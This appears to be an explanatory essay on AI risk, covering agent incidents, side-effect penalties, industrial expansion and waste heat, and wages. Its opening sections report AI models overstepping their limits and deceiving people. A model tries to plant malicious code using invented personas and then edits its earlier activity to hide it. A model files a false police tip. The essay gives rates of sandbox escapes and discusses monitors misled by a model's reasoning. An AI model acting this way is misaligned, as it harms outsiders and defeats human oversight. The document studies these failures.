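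Imperfect concern fits the results better than strict indifference, because an indifferent system would have had no reason to stop when it learned that the target was real. The models gave some weight to avoiding harm to outsiders, or at least to the rules against it, but too little to make them check. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. It stopped all further contact in replays where a note from the operator prohibited access. These experiments cannot distinguish regard for the victims from obedience to the operator.

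The restraint also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

### Deception and a false police tip

The finding of no concealment applies only to those four cases. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave several models internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

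In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, the task was misconfigured, and the agent wrongly believed it had no legitimate solution. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

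A model can do similar things without attacking anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server it should have left alone, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effects.

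One incident involved a false tip about an unsolved murder. As Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police site and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

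This is a clear case of harm without hostility, and it took almost no competence. Haiku is the small, cheap model in the Claude family, and filling in a form is easy. If detectives had received the tip, it would have harmed them and a grieving family, neither of whom had any part in the task.

### How often models overstep

Incidents show that something can happen but not how often, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the same situations to measure the frequency. In one test, a capture-the-flag task has no solution within the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behavior. The score is the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. A second test counts attempts to escape a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the model, during ordinary programming work.

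| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The tests put models in unusually difficult positions, so these numbers are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. They are also hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

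The rates don't climb steadily with capability, which suggests that competence itself doesn't make models reckless. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion for models from several developers. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that the details of training matter a great deal.

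Training may also explain why models from the same company differ so much on the sandbox test, from 70% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not confirmed the cause but mainly suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in its training tasks. Its earlier research showed that learning to do this can lead a model to cross boundaries in other situations.

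Changes to training seem to have helped. Anthropic ran 12 simulated scenarios designed to draw out biased reasoning and graded the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

That drop may overstate the improvement in real use. Anthropic warns that as models become more capable, they may recognize tests and behave better only during them.

Low failure rates have misled people before. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions 25.0% of the time and Mythos Preview 0.8%. But in another test, where part of the model's output was already written for it, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of cases. Anthropic's audits before the release of Mythos 5 also gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as what followed.

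A falling rate of overstepping also does not guarantee less damage. AISI points out that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated just as often, because their methods may be harder to detect and more damaging when they work. If a successor oversteps a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises tenfold. Nobody has good numbers for the damage per incident, which matters more than frequency for the argument about far more competent systems.

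### Putting a price on side effects

Long before language models could act on the internet, researchers tried to write a general aversion to side effects into an agent's objective. An incomplete goal can be dangerous because it leaves out most of what people value. Instead of trying to list everything people value, the researchers wanted to tell the system to do its job while changing as little else as possible.

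In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed having an AI maximize u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets how heavily impact counts. One way to calculate R is to describe the world by a vast list of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and compare their values with what they would have been if the AI had never been switched on. The list needn't contain anything people care about. The hope is that an AI remaking the world would disturb so many quantities that it couldn't avoid a large penalty.

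Some changes matter much more than others, however. Moving a chair and smashing a vase both alter a room, but only moving the chair can be undone. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) therefore penalized an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Smashing the vase incurs a large penalty because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

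Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their agent has its real task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never pursues. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it *could* achieve those other goals:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / Scale) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and R′ is the reward after the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same quantity if it did nothing. Scale is the total the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and it keeps the choice of units from affecting the penalty. λ sets the size of the penalty for a given change.

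The method takes the absolute value of the difference, so it penalizes gaining ability as much as losing it. An agent that seized a power station would become much better at achieving most goals, so the method would penalize it even if it broke nothing. The method is therefore relevant to resource acquisition as well as to smashed vases.

One of the experiments used a gridworld, a small board on which a robot moves one square at a time. A box blocks the robot's way to an exit. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out again. A longer route leaves the box movable. The robot takes the shortest route without the penalty but the longer one with it, even when the auxiliary goals are random and not specifically about boxes.

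An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty works. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 per move. The short route takes four moves and the long one six. The one auxiliary goal involves moving the box, and the robot would still be able to score 5 on it after doing nothing. Pushing the box into the corner reduces that to 0, a scaled penalty of 5/5 = 1. The long route causes small changes that add up to a penalty of 0.2, and standing still loses no points.

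| λ | Short route | Long route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 | −19 | −1 | 0 |

At λ = 0 the robot ruins the box, at 5 it goes around, and at 25 it does nothing. Any value between 2.5 and 20 gives the desired result. A designer who doesn't know the range could start with a high λ and lower it until the robot moves. This works well here because the first useful behavior to appear is also the safe one. In a more complicated world, the first plan to become worthwhile might have a serious effect that the auxiliary goals don't capture.

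In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method beyond tiny boards, in a larger artificial world based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Agents needed only one random auxiliary goal to avoid many side effects while still completing their tasks.

### Compared with what?

Any impact penalty needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the actual one. A bad baseline can itself give the agent a reason to do harm.

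The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was at the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline with a dish of sushi travelling along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi would change the world from its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away first. On a larger scale, such an agent would have reason to obstruct other people's plans.

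A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, which gives the agent no reason to interfere with the diner. But suppose the agent's job is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so if the penalty covers every difference from that world, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. By the same logic, an AI that cured a dying patient would have a reason to let the patient die afterwards.

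The formula above avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing *from that moment on*. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe. But the agent may then have no incentive to correct effects it has already set in motion. If a robot opens a door and rain starts to come in, leaving the door open counts as doing nothing, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it. A careful enough calculation could penalize the robot for the rain when it opens the door, but only if the calculation can predict the rain.

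A more fundamental problem with penalizing impact is that people often want large effects. A cure for a common cancer would change hospitals, pensions and the size of the population, and the penalty would count all of these changes against the cure. The wanted effects could be exempted, but someone would have to specify them, which again requires listing what people care about.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way around this for some tasks. In their example, people need two coordinates to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Two AIs each work out one coordinate, and each assesses its impact on the assumption that the other is never switched on. One coordinate is useless alone, so each AI expects to change almost nothing, but with both coordinates people can hit the asteroid. The method works only if people can split the task into harmless halves and have already decided that they want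 the large effect. It would be of little use for an AI with an open-ended job such as running an economy.

### Teaching language models to stop

Most of these penalties date from a period when a typical agent acted in a small world with a known list of possible actions. They fit language-model agents badly, because it is very hard to calculate how sending an email would change what an agent on the open internet could achieve. An agent that estimated its own impact would also include its mistaken beliefs in the estimate. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and on that assumption its malicious package would have no impact on real people.

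Anthropic trains models to recognize when to give up. It takes an ordinary training task, makes it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get past the obstacle. This avoids having to define impact or choose a baseline, but Anthropic still has to decide which obstacles are legitimate.

Usefulness suffered here too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few of these tasks and one without them. The second was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests used at the time, so Anthropic released it, but now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a partly trained version of the model and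 continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Some remedies are much simpler. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. That is a large effect for a change of a few sentences, but the change helps only when the developer has foreseen that the task might break.

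Developers can also restrict what a model can do, whatever it has learned. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that, after the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also uses monitors that can block dangerous actions. But monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by errors in it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because it took the model's references to a simulation as evidence that no harm was being done. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

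### From small incidents to far more competent systems

These incidents support only limited conclusions, because the models were told to attack something, often had no legitimate way to succeed, and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic later simulated an earlier incident in which an OpenAI system had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did in 38% of runs. Bad training seems to be a large part of the problem, and developers can improve training.

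Still, the incidents are direct evidence for one part of the argument. Systems trained to be helpful harmed strangers as a step toward completing a task. Mythos 5 looked for money during part of its run because its plan required a payment, which is a small, real example of a system seeking resources for a goal unrelated to wealth. However, it tried to acquire only what the exercise needed, and nothing in the run suggests it was seeking more.

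A more competent model might avoid some of these failures, since it should be less likely to mistake the internet for a simulation or a real company for a fictional one. But Mythos 5 could already recognize most of the evidence when it saw each piece separately, so lack of ability was not the main problem. More competence would not fix a habit of reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue, and it could make that reasoning more persuasive to the people and monitors checking it.

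The damage stayed small mostly because of defences outside the models. The repository took down the package, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI's security staff noticed strange traffic and shut everything down within about an hour of finding the cause. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. These defences worked against systems that people could still catch and switch off, so their success is weak evidence that they would work against a system far more competent than the people watching it.

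## How far industrial expansion could change the conditions people live in

The systems in those incidents could act only through computers and the people who use them. Heating the planet or taking over its farmland would require mines, power plants and factories. An AI might come to control these through industrial expansion, the rapid growth of factories, power plants and computers built and run mainly by AI and robots.

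Nobody has started such an expansion. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 terawatt-hours (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026), so data centers used about 1.7% of it. Their average power use was 55 gigawatts, roughly 0.3% of the 20 terawatts that people use across all forms of energy. Consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, but people still finance, build and supply every one of them.

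### From software to factories

The most detailed account of how this could change is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that developers build AGI but that no other new technology arrives, and examines what would happen to physical production.

An AI that could do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate machinery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but someone had to program each motion in advance at great expense. Robots would also be cheap compared with wages. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, the savings would cover its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

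Growth speeds up once robots can build more robots. Today an extra factory is little use without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could build robots to staff new factories, most output could go into more factories, power plants and robots, which could produce still more.

The starting assumption is the weakest part of this argument. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. The move from remote work to physical work is plausible but unproven. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is much simpler than maintaining a steel mill.

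### How fast output could double

Binder's estimate comes from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. For example, steelmakers buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. With data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out, one can calculate the fastest rate at which the industries together could reproduce themselves. If that rate is g per year, output doubles every ln 2 / g years.

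*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the first article in Binder's technical series, applies this to 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. The results depend on how hard the factories run and how much of their output people consume:

| | Plants run as in a national emergency | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
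| Some output consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These doubling times account for poorer ores, more expensive energy, and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run no harder than they do now, output still doubles in just over two years. Binder adds that a doubling time of about a year agrees with other estimates, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. All of these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

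They also describe an automated economy that already exists. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the start. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, and the ordinary economy adds a fixed share s of its output each year. If each unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, the time until total output has doubled is

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

If g = 0.6 and k = 2, for example, the first doubling takes 5.4 years when the ordinary economy contributes 5% of its output and 3.2 years when it contributes 20%. Later doublings get shorter and approach 1.2 years. In Binder's fuller model, which has 71 sectors, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

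### What could slow it down

Several readers of Part 1 doubted that production could grow so evenly. One thought that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, since chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small enough part of the total for extra investment to make up for long lead times, but admitted that he had not investigated this in detail. Recent shortages give the reader's objection some support. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, that it expects to last at least until the end of 2027, and says that gas turbines and grid connections are also scarce. Tech companies have plenty of money to spend on all of these. But human labor limits each of the industries involved, so the shortages are weaker evidence of what would happen without that limit.

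Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. If people stay in control and want only a comfortable life, growth could stop when they have one. Those who replied suggested arms races and ideological projects, either of which could absorb any amount of production. An AI with its own goals would not need customers, because it could use the output itself.

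Some tasks might resist automation. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short again, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to the one that remained. This is good reason to think that such tasks wouldn't stop growth in the first few years. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, so a task that people could never automate would eventually stop it.

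Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle, except for oil. Building four times today's stock of capital would largely use up recoverable oil, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would double in size closer to every two years than every year. Copper would also get much more expensive to mine, though aluminum can replace it in most wiring.

Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* points out that many machines are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are about 90% efficient, so nobody can make them ten times more efficient. This is a strong objection to forecasts that rely on endless invention, but Binder's calculation assumes that production methods stay as they are. The limits also matter for the environment, because if machines can't become much more efficient, a hundred times as much output from the same kinds of industry will need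 something like a hundred times as much energy.

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson describes three eras in which the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, then every 1,000, and now every 15. This shows that growth can speed up enormously, but three eras are too few to predict a fourth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, since laws, wars or a lack of interest could keep growth far below what the machinery would allow.

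### Waste heat

Such an expansion would heat the planet even if it released no carbon dioxide, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a motor or a computer. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts current use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square meters, that comes to about 0.04 watts per square meter.

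Waste heat from human energy use now amounts to only about 0.04 watts per square meter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare it with the 2.7 watts per square meter that greenhouse gases from human activity add. A hundredfold rise in energy use, which is fewer than seven doublings, would bring waste heat to about 4 watts per square meter, which is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

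Balbi and Lingam also give a simple formula for the warming:

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

T is the Earth's average surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square meter, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square meter), and A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3). The table applies the formula to larger and larger economies that run on nuclear or other fuels.

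| Rise in energy use | Waste heat (W/m²) | Direct warming | Years at 3% annual growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 78 | 3.3 |
| 100-fold | 4 | 1.2 °C | 156 | 6.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 40 | 11 °C | 234 | 10 |
| 10,000-fold | 400 | 80 °C | 312 | 13 |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor that warm air holds. With feedbacks, the usual best estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 3 °C, and a hundredfold rise in energy use should eventually cause similar warming. That would be very harmful, but most people could survive it. Another three or four doublings would bring an average rise of 11 °C or more, which would make much of the inhabited world lethally hot.

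At 3% growth, people would have more than two centuries of warning. In Balbi and Lingam's example, growth of around 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in about 1,000 years or less. Doubling every year would produce the same total growth in about 14 years.

However, energy use would probably not double every year from the start. An all-electric economy would begin from today's electricity supply, which averages 3.3 terawatts, and would need a little over nine doublings to reach 2,000 terawatts. If the whole world followed Binder's American model, the first two doublings would take six years. If the remaining doublings took one year each, the total would be about 13 years. If they took two years each, it would be about 20.

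Nachtrieb and Smith consider a milder case, in which AI raises the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. If all energy use grew at 15%, a hundredfold rise would take 33 years. Their evidence is that AI's own electricity use has grown at about that rate, which is a weak basis for a forecast, since small industries often grow fast for a while. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a space company, and the paper concludes that continued growth will require leaving the Earth.)

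Unlike the warming effect of carbon dioxide, waste heat stops when the machines stop, so anyone able to switch them off could end the problem, although the oceans would take a long time to cool. The oceans are also slow to warm, so during very rapid growth the temperature would lag well behind the heat output. If people waited to measure the warming before acting, they would act several doublings of heat output too late.

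### Energy that adds less heat

How much heat an economy adds depends on where its energy comes from. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of it becomes extra heat. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power mostly use energy that would become heat anyway. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether these sources could meet demand that keeps growing exponentially.

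There is enough sunlight, but solar panels add some heat because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, the panels absorb 20 more units of heat and light out of every 100 than the ground did. If they turn 20 of those 100 units into electricity, each unit of electricity comes with about one unit of extra heat. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat per unit of electricity, so solar power in a bright desert delays the problem by less than two doublings. Panels floating on the sea, which is already dark, would add hardly any heat.

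Solar panels would need a great deal of space, though. Sunlight at the surface averages very roughly 200 watts per square meter, so panels with 20% efficiency would produce about 40 watts per square meter. Supplying 2,000 terawatts would take 50 million square kilometers of panels, which is a third of the world's land and about as much as all its farms and pastures. Doubling the efficiency would halve the area, but one more doubling of the economy would cancel that out.

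Even covering the entire planet with solar panels would not support rapid growth for long. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 8,600 times as much energy as people use. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of it after 13 years.

Beyond that point, growth has to move into space, where machines can radiate their heat away without warming the Earth. Power beamed back to the ground would still add heat. Nearly all the available energy is also in space, since the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An expanding AI would therefore have strong reasons to go there, and people might hope that it would then leave the Earth alone.

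### Why an indifferent system might use the Earth as well

Nate Soares argues that this hope is misplaced if the system is truly indifferent. As in his model with Benson-Tilsen, the system could use the Earth as well as the Sun, and would do so whenever that yielded more resources than it used. Living matter meets this condition because it holds more energy than it takes to collect, which is why animals eat plants.

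Soares also offers a rough guess that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he had not checked it for years. The guess is fairly close. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 6 kilograms of dry matter per square meter of land. Burning that would release around 110 megajoules, while a day's sunlight delivers about 17.

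By the same numbers, a system that already works in space has little to gain from Earth. All the planet's plants hold about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches it in one day, and they can be burned only once. A little trouble or delay, or very slight concern for the people living on Earth, could therefore outweigh the gain.

Soares's second point is that if a system surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture its output, the Earth would freeze. People would survive only if the system deliberately left a gap, and an indifferent system would have no reason to do so. This route to extinction does not depend on anyone's body or garden being worth burning. It is more convincing, but only for a system that can build on that scale.

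Soares also argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. The first superintelligence would therefore have a reason to get rid of those people even if it wanted nothing they owned. This seems less certain than he suggests, because a system that powerful could instead take control of the factories that make advanced chips.

The earlier stages of expansion may be more dangerous than the argument about the Sun implies. An AI with a small industrial base cannot yet build in space, so the most valuable resources within its reach would be the mines, rivers, ports and power lines that people already use. People would also be best able to resist at that stage.

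### What other species' extinctions suggest

Humans have already put many other species in a similar position. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, concluded that changes in land use, mainly the spread of farming, had harmed nature on land more than any other cause since 1970. It estimated that around a million species face extinction. Its 2023 assessment of invasive species found that plants and animals people moved to new places played a part in 60% of recorded extinctions. Some of those introductions were deliberate and others accidental, such as rats escaping from ships, but hardly anyone involved wanted to wipe out native species.

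In a 2023 essay for Noema, four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, deny that such cases show a general tendency for intelligent species to eliminate less intelligent ones. Their counterexample is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, and many of them were probably more intelligent than plants.

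Plants have no goals, but they may have killed most other species by changing conditions faster than those species could adapt. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone decides who survives, but it supports the argument that AI systems could harm people through indifference.

People differ in several ways from the species that human expansion has threatened. Species that live on one island or in one valley are especially easy to wipe out, while people live on every continent and can survive in the Arctic or the Sahara. Rats and crows, which are similarly adaptable, have benefited from human expansion. People can also grow food indoors, build shelters and notice what is happening to them. The most important difference is that people own the machines used for industrial expansion and could refuse to fuel them.

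These differences protect people much better against extinction than against mass death. Eight billion people depend on farmland and a stable climate, and sealed shelters with indoor farms would feed only a small fraction of them. Human expansion has also been slow by comparison, and nobody has yet had to adapt to a competitor for land that doubles its numbers every year or two.

### Whether extinction would need intent

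A team at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to describe a way in which AI could kill everyone. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, explains the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and considered three means:

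- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone. The AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
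- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would be, and industry can already make them.

The conclusion was that extinction would be very hard to cause but could not be ruled out. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and then keep operating without human support. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all these capabilities, perhaps even unintentionally.

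The claim about accidents is convincing for the scenarios the team studied. For example, industry releases roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of sulfur hexafluoride, an extremely strong greenhouse gas that insulates electrical switchgear. If releases doubled annually along with the rest of the economy, 300 million tonnes would build up in about 15 years. Long before then, someone could have switched to another insulator, and the waste heat of such an economy would already have made the planet unlivable.

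But the harm from waste heat would itself be accidental. The team asked how an AI might exploit threats that people already worry about, and those don't include an automated economy that keeps growing. Such an economy needs control of physical systems and independence from human labor, two of the four requirements. It doesn't need AI systems that aim for extinction, only ones that are unconcerned about whether people can live with the results.

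A system could aim for human extinction without hostility, as Bostrom's paper-clip maker illustrates. If it had already taken control of the world, it would be under no time pressure and could kill isolated survivors over centuries, whereas most of the difficulties in the RAND scenarios come from having to kill everyone while people can still fight back.

The study also set a very high bar by counting only the death of every human being. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, distinguishes between extinction and a collapse from which people could never recover. The study would not count an expansion that left a few thousand people alive at the poles, but most readers would not find that outcome reassuring.

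Richards and colleagues place more weight on the years before any of this becomes possible. Their section "Requirements for Speciocide" lists three ways in which one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI can do none of these on its own, because people supply its energy, chips and raw materials. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to preserve people, since it would need them much as people need plants for oxygen. They allow that an AI might decide people were unnecessary if mining, shipping, power generation and chipmaking all became fully automated. But they expect this automation to take a long time, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene.

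The dependence they describe is real, and it is the best reason to think no current system could do anything like this. It is also temporary, as Samuel Butler feared, and Binder's estimates suggest it could end within years of AGI rather than generations. Their expectation that robotics will lag far behind software may still prove right, in which case the checkpoints will be spread out and people will have time to use them.

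Even with checkpoints on industrial expansion, governments could find it hard to stop. As Binder argues, a country that refused to automate would see its neighbors grow richer and better armed, so every government would be tempted to approve the next factory. The early checkpoints are the easiest to enforce, because the machines still need human workers, but the harm is also hardest to see at that stage. If waste heat doubled five times from today's level, it would still add less than half as much warming as greenhouse gases do now.

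## Why being useful protects people, and what AI could do to wages

As long as machines need human workers, whoever runs the machines has a selfish reason to keep those workers alive and well. If a baker falls ill, the customers lose their bread and the landlord may lose the rent, so they have some interest in the baker's health even if none of them likes the baker. This interest doesn't guarantee kindness, since slave owners also wanted to keep useful workers alive. But it has meant that people without savings or powerful friends can usually find someone who gains by paying them.

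How much being useful protects a person depends on how much others would lose without them, and that depends on what a replacement costs. If the shop next door sells the same loaf at the same price, the baker's customers would lose almost nothing without the baker. Yudkowsky makes this point with the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who would pay $77 for a cookie only if it were worth more than that to him and he couldn't get one for less. AI that could do every job would be a possible replacement for everyone at once.

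### Comparative advantage

The usual reassurance is that people can gain by trading even with someone who is better at everything. Yudkowsky explains why with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 and 20). If Sylvania instead makes only hot dogs, 45 of them, and swaps 15 for 30 of Freedonia's buns, it works 45 hours. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, a total of 25 hours. Both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

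This works because the two countries have different opportunity costs. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, and both countries gain if they trade 2 buns for each hot dog. The same would be true if Freedonia were a thousand times faster at making both foods.

But people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Suppose the Sylvanians need 30 of each item to survive and can work only 40 hours. On their own they could make 24 of each. By trading at the same price they could have nearly 27 of each, which is still too little. The wage they can earn through trade is below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage a person can survive on.

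The example also assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. They can always stop trading and spend 50 hours making their own lunch, so trade can't leave them worse off than that. They lose this fallback if Freedonians buy up the wheat fields or take them. Yudkowsky says that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labor continues to exist, and that this assumption failed for horses because it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

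### Wages measured in compute

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what people would earn if AI could do every job. He assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. This includes physical work, which AI does by controlling machines. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

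X = L + Q / α

where L is the human labor spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one worker. α can differ greatly between tasks. It might be very high for therapy, for example, if an AI needs a lot of compute to make up for lacking a human touch.

Restrepo divides work into two types. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, so as it grows, either more of this work gets done or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and moving goods. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely valuable. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

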